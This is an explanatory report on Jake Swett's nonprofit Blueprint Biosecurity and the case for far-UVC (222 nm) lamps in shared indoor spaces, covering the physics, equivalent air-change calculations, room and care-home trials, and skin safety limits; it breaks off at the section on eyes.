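# Jake Swett and Blueprint Biosecurity's plan for far-UVC light in indoor air

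## What is far-UVC, and why does Jake Swett want it in shared rooms?

Far-UVC is ultraviolet light with a wavelength of about 200 to 235 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). Like other germicidal ultraviolet, it inactivates viruses and bacteria, but it penetrates tissue so weakly that it may be safe to use in occupied rooms. Most far-UVC lamps on sale emit at 222 nm. Jacob (Jake) Swett, a physicist by training, founded the nonprofit Blueprint Biosecurity in 2023 and runs it. He wants these lamps in the ceilings of classrooms, gyms, restaurants and other places where people share air, as a standing defence against colds, flu and the next pandemic. In 2025 the nonprofit published *Blueprint for Far-UVC* (the Blueprint), a report of more than 250 pages on the technology.

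### Why 222 nm and not 254 nm

Ultraviolet begins just past the violet end of the visible spectrum. Physicists divide it into UVA, UVB and UVC, with UVC covering wavelengths from 100 to 280 nm. The ozone layer blocks the sun's UVC, so people on the ground are exposed to it only from lamps.

For most of the past century, germicidal UV came from mercury lamps, which emit mainly at 254 nm. Gavriel Kleinwaks, who works on indoor air at the advocacy group 1Day Sooner, and Karam Elabd explain in Works in Progress' *Seeing the light* that DNA and RNA absorb light at this wavelength, which forms new bonds between their bases and stops the microbe from copying its genome. Human cells also carry DNA, and 254 nm light reaches living cells in the skin and eye. In *Far-UVC light* (2018), Welch, Buonanno and colleagues describe conventional lamps as a cause of cancer and cataracts. Installers therefore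 keep conventional germicidal UV inside ducts or above people's heads, behind louvres that block more than 95% of the output.

Proteins absorb light much more strongly at 222 nm. The outermost layer of human skin, the stratum corneum, consists of dead cells full of protein and absorbs most of the light. The tear layer does the same on the eye. A virus or bacterium is a micrometre or less across, which is too thin to absorb the light before it reaches the genome. Swett explained the difference between far-UVC and ordinary ultraviolet this way in *Killing viruses with light, with Jacob Swett*, an episode of Patrick McKenzie's podcast Complex Systems, and added that the details are more complicated. One complication is that tissue dims light gradually with depth, so researchers have had to measure how much reaches living cells. *Far-UVC Light*, David Brenner's 2025 slide deck for the US Food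 and Drug Administration, still lists the physics first among his reasons for thinking the light safe. Brenner is also a co-author of the 2018 paper.

The light comes almost entirely from krypton chloride (KrCl) lamps. An electric current makes krypton and chlorine bond briefly, and the resulting molecule releases its energy as a 222 nm photon. About 10 to 20% of the output is at longer, more hazardous wavelengths, so a lamp for an occupied room needs a filter to block them, and the safety argument applies only to filtered lamps.

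Far-UVC is not the stronger germicide. Welch and colleagues blew H1N1 influenza through a benchtop chamber, in droplets about the size of those people breathe out, and lit it with filtered KrCl lamps. Survival fell exponentially with dose:

S = e^(−kD)

Here S is the fraction of virus still infectious, D is the dose, and k is the virus's susceptibility, which was 1.8 cm²/mJ. On that curve, 1.6 mJ/cm² inactivates 95% of the virus. An earlier team with a similar chamber needed only 1.1 mJ/cm² at 254 nm, but people might be able to sit safely under 222 nm light.

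### Irradiance, dose and air changes

Irradiance is the light power reaching each unit of area, measured here in microwatts per square centimetre (µW/cm²). Midday sun delivers roughly 100,000 µW/cm² across all its wavelengths, about 100,000 times a far-UVC level of 1 µW/cm².

Dose is irradiance multiplied by time, in millijoules per square centimetre (mJ/cm²). Someone who spends an eight-hour working day under a steady 1 µW/cm² receives 28.8 mJ/cm². An airborne influenza virus in the same light receives the 1.6 mJ/cm² in about 27 minutes.

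Engineers measure ventilation in air changes per hour, where one air change is a roomful of clean air. Lamps and filters are rated in equivalent air changes per hour (eACH), the ventilation rate that would remove infectious particles as fast as the device inactivates or removes them. Richard Williamson, Blueprint Biosecurity's research director, writes in Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends at least 5 air changes per hour in workplaces, and that American operating rooms must have 20.

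The three quantities are related through k. Multiplying influenza's k of 1.8 cm²/mJ by 1 µW/cm² and converting seconds to hours gives about 6.5 eACH. This theoretical result assumes even light, well-mixed air and a virus that behaves in a classroom as it did in a 4-litre chamber.

### Swett, his organisation and its report

Swett studied physics and applied mathematics at Missouri State University and worked on nanotechnology at the aerospace company Lockheed Martin. In his Roots of Progress Institute profile, *Jake Swett*, he recalls a water desalination membrane that worked but cost a hundred times too much to be practical. He later earned a doctorate in nanotechnology at Oxford and decided that academia was not for him. He also co-founded altLabs, a research nonprofit, according to *Jacob Swett (Jake)*, his biography at MATS, a research fellowship where he mentors.

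Swett moved into biosecurity because of COVID-19. He says he led the work behind *The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2021), in which the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a panel of former US politicians and officials, proposed spending about $10 billion a year to end the threat of pandemics by 2030. The Commission thanked him in the acknowledgments for his leadership but did not list him as a commissioner or staff member. He also describes the programme as a roadmap for "technologies like Far-UVC". That is a generous reading, because the Commission did not name far-UVC, though it did propose engineering buildings against germs with affordable air filtration and sterilization, better airflow design and self-sterilizing surfaces.

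Swett says little came of the recommendations, and he started Blueprint Biosecurity to pursue them. The organisation is named after its method, the Blueprint, which a copy of its homepage at Longterm Wiki defines as "an actionable plan for safely speeding up the vetting and implementation" of a promising intervention. After publishing a Blueprint, the staff look for partners in government, industry, academia and philanthropy to carry it out. They also work on reusable respirators and on glycol vapours, which disinfect air chemically.

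The far-UVC report dates from 2025, though some references give 2024. Williamson announced the preprint on 10 March 2025, after two years of work, and the final version followed on 5 June, according to a copy of the publication page at Longterm Wiki. A commentary by Sally Huang (2025), in *Lighting The Way*, appeared the next day. The wrong year may come from a separate 2024 preprint, a policy review of far-UV. That review accompanies the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Evaluating the Health and Policy Implications of FAR-UV Technology* (2024), the record of a workshop Williamson attended.

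The Blueprint's suggested citation lists only the organisation as author, and Swett told McKenzie that a lot of the Blueprint "is actually credited to" Williamson. Its findings are therefore the organisation's, while Swett makes his own case in interviews and articles.

### Clean water, dirty air

That case starts with a comparison to drinking water. Typhoid killed more than 300,000 Americans between the 1860s and 1920. Cities built sand filters from the 1890s, Jersey City began continuous chlorination in 1908, and by the 1920s typhoid deaths had fallen by two-thirds. Nobody did the equivalent for air, and respiratory viruses are the large class of infection that rich countries are still exposed to.

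Swett's explanation begins with miasma, the old belief that bad air causes disease. His two accounts of its influence do not quite fit together. On his Roots of Progress page, miasma theory led health officials to work on ventilation until germ theory turned their attention to water. In the interview with McKenzie, miasma theory itself led to much of the water clean-up, because sewage stank. In both accounts, once doctors had discarded miasma, a colleague who proposed that a germ travelled by air seemed to be reviving an outdated idea.

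The evidence for airborne spread built up anyway, notably through the work of William and Mildred Wells in the 1930s. Kleinwaks and Elabd recount the best-known early results with ultraviolet light. In 1936 the surgeon Deryl Hart put germicidal lamps in operating rooms at Duke University Hospital, and wound infections fell from 11.6% to 0.2%. In 1937 researchers installed lamps in the upper part of classrooms at the Germantown Friends School in Philadelphia. When a record measles epidemic reached the city a few years later, 14.5% of susceptible children in the treated rooms fell ill, compared with 55% in the others.

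Swett attributes the field's later decline mainly to penicillin, which manufacturers scaled up at the end of the Second World War. Doctors could watch a patient recover on the new drug, but they couldn't see the infections a lamp had prevented. Vaccines against measles and polio shifted attention further towards medicine. Some wartime research on airborne disease had also moved into classified weapons programmes, and the people who knew the subject grew old and died.

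Penicillin was one cause, and disappointing follow-up trials were another. In 1945–46 New York health officials tried to repeat the Philadelphia result in large rural schools. In Port Byron, 90.4% of susceptible pupils in treated classrooms caught measles, compared with 83% in untreated ones. The lamps appeared to help children who did not ride the school bus, with 69.2% infected in treated classrooms and 77.4% in untreated ones. *Why are we not using upper-room ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) more?*, a history on a forum for effective altruists, attributes the decline of the lamps to design flaws in the unsuccessful studies, new measures against tuberculosis, and safety fears that it treats as mostly unjustified. Swett told McKenzie that poorer children in the failed replications probably avoided infection at school and then caught it on crammed buses or in crowded homes.

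His reading is plausible. If penicillin alone displaced ultraviolet, a working technology has gone unused for eighty years. But ultraviolet may instead have failed because people caught infections on the buses, which would mean that a lamp can clear its own room and still leave nearly everyone infected. The comparison with water is weakest here, because one chlorine feed at one reservoir protected all of Jersey City, whereas people breathe out germs in every room they enter, so each room needs its own device.

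### A defence that runs by itself

Swett likes ceiling lamps because they run whenever the room is open and require no effort from the people below, whereas masks and distancing depend on what people do each day. McKenzie compared this with the decades it took to get surgeons to wash their hands, and Swett agreed. Somebody still has to buy and maintain the lamps. Huang, who studies decontamination technology in hospitals, points out that ultraviolet robots and advanced air filters remain underused there despite good evidence that they work.

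Far-UVC's other attraction is that it can work before anyone identifies the germ. In *What if There Was Never a Pandemic Again?*, a *New York Times* opinion article, Pannu and Swett (2023) observed that soap, flushing toilets and clean tap water prevent outbreaks "without our needing to know each pathogen's name". They wanted protection against infection built into buildings, as fire protection already is, and suggested light bulbs that also emit germ-killing wavelengths safe for people. A vaccine, by contrast, can't be developed until its target is known. Welch and colleagues expect new influenza strains and drug-resistant bacteria to differ little from known ones in their susceptibility to UVC. Susceptibility varies more among unrelated viruses. Kleinwaks and Elabd note that a virus with a large genome, such as a coronavirus, has more bonds for the light to break than one with a small genome,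 such as a parvovirus. A lamp can therefore work on an unknown pathogen from the first day, but how quickly it inactivates that pathogen won't be known until someone measures it.

Swett's "best guess" is to start by installing far-UVC lamps where many people spend a long time together and mix outside their usual circles, such as classrooms, gyms, restaurants, places of worship, public transport and long-term care homes. People exercising exhale more aerosol and inhale more of everyone else's, which he says can raise the risk of infection more than tenfold. Loud restaurants are a pet peeve of his because diners who have to shout emit more particles.

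McKenzie gave the epidemiological argument for a partial rollout. An outbreak grows when each case infects more than one other person on average and shrinks when each infects fewer, so lamps in a limited set of busy rooms could matter a great deal if they lowered that average from 1.02 to 0.98. They would matter less against a virus with an average of 3, but would still slow its spread.

The rooms where the most disease spreads may not be the first to get lamps. Swett expects early sales to go to hospitals that bear some of the cost of infections and to professional athletes who could lose a medal because of a cold. A restaurant gets only a small share of the benefit when its customers stay well.

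### The odds of another pandemic

Swett's argument for urgency rests on pandemics, though ordinary colds and flu would justify some of this effort. He told McKenzie that rigorous analyses, which he did not name, put the base rate of pandemics at "2-3% per year", which he described as "a 30% chance each decade."

The 30% figure for a decade is too high for the annual figure. It comes from multiplying 3% by ten, which gives the expected number of pandemics in a decade (0.3), not the chance of at least one. If the annual probability p is constant and the years are independent, the chance over ten years is 1 − (1 − p)^10. That is about 18% at 2% a year and about 26% at 3%. A 30% chance would require 3.5% a year.

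The slip doesn't weaken his argument much, because the once-a-century view he was arguing against implies a little under 10% a decade, and his range is still double or nearly triple that. A bigger weakness is that he doesn't name his source for the annual rate.

He also claims that the cost of pandemics, averaged over time, "far dominates" the cost of everyday respiratory illness, which he puts in the low hundreds of billions of dollars a year in the United States. The Commission expected COVID-19 to cost the country more than $16 trillion, and 2 to 3% of that is $320 billion to $480 billion a year. By these estimates pandemics do cost more, though "far dominates" is a strong way to describe the difference.

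None of this includes deliberate or accidental release. Swett says the base rate also leaves out any increase from people's growing ability to engineer biology. He calls the risks from state weapons programmes, laboratory leaks and bioterrorists "nontrivial" but doesn't put a number on them. *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats*, a policy proposal he wrote with his colleague Aman Patel for rebuilding.tech, warns that progress in synthetic biology and artificial intelligence "may also provide bad actors with new capabilities" for biological attack. Swett and Patel object to a federal system built around "one bug, one drug", in which each new threat sets off a development cycle that can take years and cost billions. They argue that far-UVC, air filtration, glycol vapours and better respirators could work against many threats at once, but that the government's advanced research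 programmes have no place for them.

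## How well does 222 nm light clear the air, and does it prevent infections?

Researchers know much more about how fast far-UVC inactivates airborne germs than about whether it keeps people from falling ill. In two full-sized rooms, far-UVC lamps removed nearly all the live germs from the air. As of December 2026, researchers do not appear to have published infection results from any randomised trial of far-UVC.

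### From a survival curve to air changes

The curve that Welch and colleagues fitted to influenza, S = e^(−kD), converts to a ventilation rate because ventilation is exponential too. Under a steady irradiance E, the live fraction of a virus after time t is e^(−kEt). In a well-mixed room with λ air changes per hour, the fraction of the original air still present is e^(−λt). Setting the exponents equal gives

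eACH = 3.6 × k × E

with k in cm²/mJ and E in µW/cm², because 1 µW/cm² delivers 3.6 mJ/cm² in an hour. At influenza's 6.5 eACH under 1 µW/cm², the live virus halves about every six and a half minutes. (Working back from the dose that inactivates 95% gives k = ln 20 / 1.6, or about 1.9 instead of 1.8, and 6.7 eACH. The difference is rounding.)

The bigger uncertainty is k itself. Six years later, the same Columbia University group measured the same influenza strain again in *222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus* (Buonanno, Kleiman and colleagues, 2024). They found a k of about 20 for 94% of the virus and 2.3 for a more resistant 6%. At a dose of 0.8 mJ/cm², 24% of the virus survives according to the 2018 curve and about 1% according to the 2024 curve. With a k of 20, the same 1 µW/cm² gives about 72 eACH for most of the virus. A lamp's rating against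 flu can therefore change tenfold depending on which of the two papers an engineer uses.

### Two full-sized rooms

Eadie, Hiwar and colleagues (2022), in *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber*, moved the test from a benchtop box to a 32 m³ chamber at the University of Leeds. They fixed five filtered KrCl lamps to the ceiling, each with a diffuser to spread the beam, and ventilated the chamber at 3 air changes per hour. They released *Staphylococcus aureus* continuously, as an infectious person in the room would release germs, and sampled the air for 50 minutes each with the lamps off and on. They chose this bacterium because it is safer to handle than the COVID-19 virus and, in Columbia's benchtop tests, was harder to inactivate than influenza or common human coronaviruses.

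At the highest setting the live bacteria fell by 98.4%, which the team converted to 184 eACH. The conversion assumes that the room has settled into a balance between release and removal. If a source releases G germs per hour into a volume V with λ air changes per hour, the concentration settles at G/(λV). Lamps worth U air changes lower it to G/((λ + U)V). The fraction remaining is therefore r = λ/(λ + U), and

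U = λ(1/r − 1) = 3 × (1/0.016 − 1) ≈ 184.

This formula magnifies small errors when the percentage is close to 100%. The standard deviation on the 98.4% was only 0.7 percentage points, but that gives the estimate a range of 128 to 322 eACH.

The team also ran the lamps at two lower settings. The last eACH figure below comes from applying the same formula to their percentage.

| Setting, five lamps | Average irradiance (µW/cm²) | Fall in live bacteria | eACH |
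|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2.0–2.7 | 98.4% | 184 |
| Medium | 0.13–0.14 | 92.0% | 35 |
| Low | 0.01 | 28.7% | 1.2 |

The high setting stayed within the threshold limit value (TLV) for skin, the maximum eight-hour dose recommended by the US occupational hygiene association ACGIH. The team based the medium setting on a stricter international guideline. Between medium and high, the average irradiance rose 15- to 20-fold but the eACH rose only about fivefold, although the two are proportional in the survival formula. Measurement error could explain some of the discrepancy. The movement of air into the beams may also matter more than their brightness when a germ survives only about 20 seconds.

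Buonanno and colleagues wanted to test far-UVC in a room where people were working. Such a test is harder to arrange because natural flu levels vary from hour to hour, and releasing even harmless microbes around people raises ethical objections. They used a room in Columbia's animal facility where staff empty used mouse cages, which releases large amounts of mouse norovirus from the bedding into the air. The virus does not harm people, and in lab tests it resisted far-UVC more than influenza did. The team installed four ceiling lamps and ran them every other week for four months.

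With the lamps on, the live virus in the air fell by 99.8%, or 412-fold (95% confidence interval 98.2% to 99.9%). The room already had 36 air changes per hour, so the Leeds formula gives 36 × 411, or about 14,800 eACH, equivalent to replacing all the air in the room four times a second. The team did not accept this figure because the room's vents left pockets of stale air where they took their samples. They assumed that only a tenth of the ventilation was effective there, which gave 1,480 eACH (confidence interval 200 to 3,600).

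Even 1,480 eACH is far more than the benchtop data predict. With the k of 2.36 that the team measured for mouse norovirus, reaching that rate would take an average irradiance of 170 µW/cm². *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, by the Danish group of Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026), gives the room's mean as 0.82 µW/cm², at which the formula predicts only 7 eACH. The rate measured in the room was about 200 times that prediction. The mismatch was smaller at Leeds, where 184 eACH should have needed about 42 µW/cm², some 15 to 20 times what the lamps delivered.

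Buonanno and colleagues suggest that benchtop tests may underestimate k. Air flows smoothly through the small test chamber but is turbulent in a room, which may expose more sides of each particle to the light. A laboratory nebuliser also makes different droplets from those that come off mouse bedding. They concede that nobody knows how much light each virus particle in the room received. Since the cause is still unknown, the benchtop figure is the more cautious choice for designers.

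### What an ordinary room would get

The percentages in these studies depend heavily on the ventilation already present. A lamp that adds 10 eACH would cut the steady level of live germs by 91% in a stuffy room with 1 air change per hour, but by only 22% in the cage-cleaning room, which has 36. The eACH figure is easier to compare between rooms, but it still depends on the germ, the lamp's position and how well the air mixes. Eadie and colleagues warn that reductions may be significantly smaller in larger rooms with poorer mixing than in their chamber.

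Protection also depends on the distance between people, which eACH does not measure. If someone inhales a neighbour's breath five seconds after it is exhaled, the light will have inactivated about 1% of the virus at 6.5 eACH and about 9% at 72 eACH. Far-UVC therefore mainly protects people from germs that have had time to spread through the room. Vivian Belenky, chief scientist at the lamp maker Aerolamp, accepts much of this in Complex Systems' *The economics of putting germicidal light in every room*. She is more sure that the lamps would slow a very contagious pandemic virus than that they would stop an average cold, which people tend to catch from long, close contact.

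Jeff Kaufman, a blogger who has campaigned for far-UVC in dance halls, modelled a more typical installation in *Contra Binder on far-UVC and filtration* (2026). His model had one $500 Aerolamp in the corner of a 30 m² room with a 2.5 m ceiling, aimed across the room, with exposure kept within the TLVs. The estimated median was 11.6 eACH, or 9.8 when averaged over the lamp's life, because the lamp dims with age. The rate would be higher for germs that far-UVC kills more easily and lower for tougher ones.

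In a room eight times larger, the same lamp provided 2.2 eACH. A filter that cleans a fixed volume of air per hour and matched the lamp in the smaller room would have dropped to an eighth of that rate, about 1.4 eACH. The lamp's rate drops less because its beam passes through more air before hitting a wall.

Belenky estimates that far-UVC provides 30 to 50 eACH. Aerolamp recommends one lamp for every 250 square feet (23 m²), and adjusting Kaufman's result to that density gives only about 15. Belenky's range may suit a more sensitive virus, but Kaufman's estimate is more useful to a buyer comparing equipment because Kaufman specifies the room and the lamp. Both estimates are well above the 5 eACH recommended for American workplaces.

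### Treating a place, counting people

A lamp that adds 10 eACH should prevent some infections, but measuring how many is difficult. Swett credits his colleague Williamson with the explanation that a trial treats a room, while infections have to be counted in people. Swett illustrated this for McKenzie by ranking medical interventions from easy to hard to test. Antibiotics are the easiest, because a sick patient takes the drug and gets better. Vaccines are harder because success means that nothing happens, but researchers can follow each vaccinated person. With masks, a participant may catch the infection while the mask is off. With lamps, a child protected in class can be infected elsewhere, which Swett blamed for the failed school trials.

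Lamps can't prevent infections that people catch elsewhere, which limits the reduction any trial can find. If people catch a share s of their infections in the lit rooms, and the lamps prevent a fraction e of those, total infections fall by s × e. Residents in one Canadian care-home trial spend three to four hours a day in the areas with lamps. If their risk were spread evenly over the day, s would be about 15%, so even lamps that prevented every infection in those areas would reduce total infections by only about 15%. The true share is probably higher, because residents mix during those hours.

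The number of people in a trial also overstates how much information it provides. Residents who share a dining room are exposed to the same outbreaks, so 40 of them provide much less independent information than 40 strangers would. Researchers therefore use cluster-randomised trials, which assign whole rooms, wards or buildings to treatment or control, and whose statistical power depends heavily on the number of clusters. Trials are also limited by whom researchers can follow. McKenzie pointed out that nobody can list everyone who passed through a subway station in a given three weeks, so trials will have to take place where the same people keep coming back, and planners will have to extrapolate the results to stations and shops.

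A trial in a few buildings can also miss benefits to people outside them, such as the family of a child who avoids an infection at school. MRC-IDE, an infectious-disease modelling group, simulated far-UVC covering a random 10% of the space outside homes. Simulated infections over a year fell by about 9% for a flu-like virus and about 4% for one resembling the COVID-19 virus. These results depend on the modellers' assumptions about how well the lamps work. To address all these difficulties, Swett proposes a large cluster-randomised trial, which his organisation is planning.

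### Care homes

Care homes suit trials of germicidal UV because residents stay in one place and fall seriously ill from respiratory viruses. Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues ran the best completed trial, reported in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (2025). They fitted four homes in South Australia with wall and ceiling units, some of them fan-assisted, that disinfect air as it passes through. The units did not use far-UVC; Kristensen and colleagues class them as conventional germicidal UV, which ordinarily means 254 nm.

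The team divided each home into two zones of about 44 beds and put the appliances in corridors, lobbies and dining rooms, but not in bedrooms. They ran the appliances in one zone for six weeks and kept them off in the other, then swapped the zones after a two-week gap. The team completed seven of these cycles between August 2021 and November 2023.

The main analysis found no statistically significant reduction in infections. Staff recorded 248 respiratory infections in control periods and 227 in treatment periods. The incidence rate ratio was 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.09, P = 0.33), meaning the infection rate was 9% lower under treatment. A second analysis, which the team added after the trial ran longer than planned, compared the long-run trends and found 2.29 infections a week with the appliances on and 2.61 with them off, a statistically significant reduction of 12.2% (P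 = 0.004).

The first result deserves more weight because the team had planned that analysis in advance. Its gap of 21 cases out of 475 is about what chance alone would produce. The second analysis fitted trends to running totals, in which each week's figure includes all the earlier ones. The team used a model meant to correct for this, but the statistical significance still depends on the correction being right. Readers have interpreted the trial differently. InSight+ (2026), an Australian medical magazine, introduced it as showing a significant reduction in cumulative infections. Facilities Dive quotes the Harvard researcher Michael Klompas as saying that the data so far show "a limited impact on preventing infections".

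The trial doesn't show that the lights failed, either. Its designers expected an 89% chance of detecting a halving of infections, a very large effect. Detecting a 10% reduction as reliably would take at least 25 times as much data, because the data needed grow roughly with the inverse square of the effect. Staff and residents also moved freely between treated and untreated zones, which would have made the zones' infection rates more alike.

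Evidence on whether air filters prevent infections is also mixed. After a UK trial in care homes, Hunter and Brainard (2026) titled their commentary *Air filters don’t stop you catching infectious respiratory diseases, landmark study indicates*. CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* concluded that they can, but only when used properly.

The only published infection figures for far-UVC in care homes appear to come from a Danish study. Kristensen and colleagues followed 635 residents of 12 homes in Vejle from November 2024 to April 2025. Ten homes carried on as usual, one got filtered 222 nm lamps in its common rooms, and one got them in common rooms and bedrooms. Average light levels were about 1 µW/cm². After adjustment for age, the home with lamps only in common rooms had 88% fewer infections needing hospital treatment than the ten comparison homes (rate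 ratio 0.12, interval 0.04 to 0.34).

It is hard to believe that the lamps caused this fall. Infections fell by only 31% in the home that also had lamps in the bedrooms, though more light should protect people at least as well. The interval for that result (0.23 to 2.07) was wide enough to include a doubling of infections. Kristensen and colleagues did not assign the homes at random, and each treated group had only one home, so they could not separate the effect of the lamps from other differences between the homes. Cleaners worked in the common rooms daily in the home with the best result, but in only one of the ten comparison homes. The count also included urinary infections, many of which come from a patient's own bacteria. At least one author is affiliated with UV Medico, which made the lamps. The researchers call their findings preliminary and ask for a randomised trial.

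Such a trial has already finished in Nova Scotia. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)*, the trial enrolled 550 residents of three care homes and randomised them by "neighbourhood", a social group of 18 to 36 people. Half the neighbourhoods got 222 nm lamps in dining rooms and main corridors, and the others got matching lights that emit no far-UVC. Neither residents nor staff were to know which lights they had, a safeguard missing in South Australia. Research Nova Scotia (2023), a provincial funder, gave a further $1.1 million to extend the work.

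AI Analytics' *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly*, a copy of the registry entry, gives 1 May 2025 as the completion date. The investigators do not appear to have published results since. Once published, the results should be more informative about far-UVC than the South Australian or Danish ones. But 550 people in neighbourhoods of that size make only about 15 to 30 clusters, and lamps that reach residents for three or four hours a day may have too small an effect to detect with so few clusters.

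### Guinea pigs and hospital sinks

Guinea pig trials avoid the problem of infections caught elsewhere, because the caged animals breathe air from a hospital ward and any tuberculosis they catch must have come through that air. Tuberculosis researchers have used this method for years. Eadie and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 35% of the animals became infected without ultraviolet and 9.5% with conventional upper-room lamps. Belenky told McKenzie that preliminary results from a far-UVC trial of this type in South Africa show 90% less transmission. She considers tuberculosis about ten times more resistant to far-UVC than flu, which would make this a demanding test. Her company sells the lamps, however, and the claim still needs a published paper to support it.

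A trial in Bolivia will measure bacteria on surfaces instead of infections. *The effects of Far-UVC irradiation* (Saber, Rojas, Williamson and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to install 40 lamps above sinks in two hospitals, one in La Paz and one in neighbouring El Alto. Half the lamps will have a filter that blocks the germicidal light, so that cleaners treat every sink alike. Sinks are a promising target because drains harbour drug-resistant bacteria, which can splash back out. In earlier samples from the two hospitals, 73% contained at least one of the species the team is looking for.

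The Bolivian trial's main outcome is whether those bacteria still grow from swabs taken in and around the sinks. PreMiEr (2026), the US research centre that funds the trial, reviewed the hospital evidence on far-UVC and found that most studies were short and run under controlled conditions. The trial will add evidence from working hospitals, but the team will not count patients' infections, and the lamps will hang in rooms without patient beds.

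## Is it safe for skin, eyes and the air people breathe?

Two organisations publish the exposure limits that far-UVC designers follow, and their limits at 222 nm now differ by a factor of 7 for eyes and 21 for skin. The evidence of safety is strongest for skin, while the evidence for eyes comes from a few small studies. The safety of indoor air depends on how bright the lamps are and how quickly ozone leaves the room.

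### Two sets of limits

Until 2022, ACGIH and the International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP) both allowed about 23 mJ/cm² of 222 nm light over eight hours, for skin and eyes alike. ACGIH then raised its limit to about 480 mJ/cm² for skin and 160 mJ/cm² for eyes. According to *Expanding the focus of UVC light as an infection prevention tool* in Ophthalmology Times, this was its first revision at such short wavelengths in nearly 50 years.

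ICNIRP has not made the same change. *On the Use of Far-UVC Radiation for Disinfection*, a 2026 critical review by Udovicic, Sperfeld and other German radiation-protection specialists, still gives ICNIRP's limit as 22.7 mJ/cm². ICNIRP's *Annual Report 2025* lists no new ultraviolet limit among the year's publications, though a group revising the laser guidelines is looking at long-term exposure below 280 nm. European Union law applies ICNIRP's limits to workers. ACGIH recommends its own limits for workplaces but does not support their use as a legal standard.

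| Eight-hour limit at 222 nm | Dose (mJ/cm²) | Constant irradiance (µW/cm²) | Time to inactivate 95% of influenza virus | eACH against influenza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNIRP, skin and eyes (also ACGIH before 2022) | 23 | 0.8 | 33 minutes | 5 |
| ACGIH, eyes | 160 | 5.6 | 4.8 minutes | 36 |
| ACGIH, skin | 480 | 16.7 | 1.6 minutes | 108 |

Each irradiance is the dose spread evenly over eight hours. The last two columns are calculated from the 2018 benchtop results for influenza, assuming the same irradiance throughout the room. On those assumptions, ICNIRP's limit permits enough far-UVC to match about the 5 air changes an hour recommended for American workplaces, and ACGIH's eye limit permits seven times as much.

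The two bodies still share a basic rule, as O'Mahoney, Wood and colleagues, in *Potential harm to the skin from unfiltered krypton chloride 'far-ultraviolet-C' lamps*, point out. Both multiply the dose D at each wavelength λ by a hazard weight S and cap the total:

Σ S(λ) × D(λ) ≤ 3 mJ/cm²

For a single wavelength, the permitted dose is 3/S, where S is the weight given to that wavelength. At 222 nm, ICNIRP's limit corresponds to a weight of 0.13, and ACGIH's limits correspond to 0.019 for eyes and 0.006 for skin.

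The old weights relied on experiments from the 1970s in which a researcher named Pitts found eye injury at about 10 mJ/cm². His equipment let through a band of light 10 nm wide, plus some stray light outside it. In 2021 the medical physicist David Sliney and his co-author Stuck argued that this had blurred the results and made the shortest wavelengths look more dangerous than they are. ACGIH adopted their new weights. Udovicic and colleagues find the criticism of Pitts reasonable but doubt that the newer studies are good enough to replace his experiments. Some of those studies tested a single researcher or a handful of volunteers, and some apparently used a light meter calibrated at 172 nm, which misreads 222 nm light unless the user applies a correction.

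### Skin

In the longest animal test of skin, David Welch and other Columbia researchers exposed hairless mice to filtered 222 nm light for eight hours a day, five days a week, for 66 weeks. The test used 96 mice and daily doses of 0, 50, 125 and 400 mJ/cm², according to Brenner's slides for the FDA. The team found no skin cancers and no increase in other skin lesions. Hairless mice suit this test because their dead outer layer of skin is 5 to 10 µm thick, compared with about 5 to 20 µm in people. They also develop skin cancer under 254 nm lamps, according to *207-nm UV Light*, an earlier safety study.

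The top dose was 17 times ICNIRP's limit but below the 480 mJ/cm² that ACGIH now allows on human skin. The groups were also small. If the team divided its mice equally, each group had 24. When none of 24 mice develops a tumour, the true rate could still be as high as 12%, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/24)).

*Long-term Effects of 222-nm ultraviolet radiation C Sterilizing Lamps on Mice* (Yamano et al., 2020) reports a shorter experiment on mice that are far more prone to cancer because they lack a gene that repairs ultraviolet damage to DNA. In the team's earlier work, 80% of such mice grew skin tumours after weekly doses of 25 mJ/cm² of UVB. The team exposed the mice in this experiment to 50 or 100 mJ/cm² of 222 nm light twice a week for ten weeks, and none grew a tumour.

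Researchers can look for harm sooner by counting cells with damaged DNA in human skin. Welch's group exposed skin from two plastic-surgery patients to 100 mJ/cm² at each of three wavelengths. The light damaged DNA in 45% of epidermal cells at 254 nm and 8% at 233 nm, and the researchers saw no damaged cells at 222 nm. Fukui's team exposed the backs of 20 volunteers to 500 mJ/cm², slightly more than ACGIH's skin limit. Nobody's skin reddened, but biopsies showed a small, statistically significant rise in DNA damage. In other tests at high doses, such damage stayed in the uppermost living cells, which the skin sheds within days.

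The highest human exposure was a self-test. Eadie and colleagues, who later ran the Leeds room experiment, exposed one person's inner forearms to as much as 18,000 mJ/cm², nearly 40 times ACGIH's limit. The skin turned faintly yellow for less than a day at 6,000 mJ/cm², but it did not redden at any dose. The researchers did not look for DNA damage.

In a 2015 test of an unfiltered 222 nm lamp, two of four volunteers developed redness and DNA damage, although only 3% of the lamp's ultraviolet output was above 250 nm. O'Mahoney and colleagues warn that unfiltered lamps may harm skin even at doses within an occupational limit. The German Commission on Radiological Protection reported in *Risks of using far-UVC radiation for disinfection in the presence of people* (2023) that nobody had studied how well lamp filters last over years of use.

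Some groups have been poorly studied. According to Brenner's slides, age, sex and skin colour made no difference to DNA damage at 222 nm in surgical samples, but the youngest donors were 20, and the dead outer layer of skin is 30% thinner in infants than in adults. Nobody appears to have tested regular exposure of injured skin. Christou and colleagues tested patients with light-sensitivity disorders in 2025, and none reacted to doses of up to 23 mJ/cm², though the researchers checked only for short-term reddening. Udovicic and colleagues describe that trial but conclude that no studies include vulnerable groups, which overstates the gap. Even so, they assume from the mouse results that far-UVC does not raise the risk of skin cancer, although they have no long-term record of exposed people.

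### Eyes

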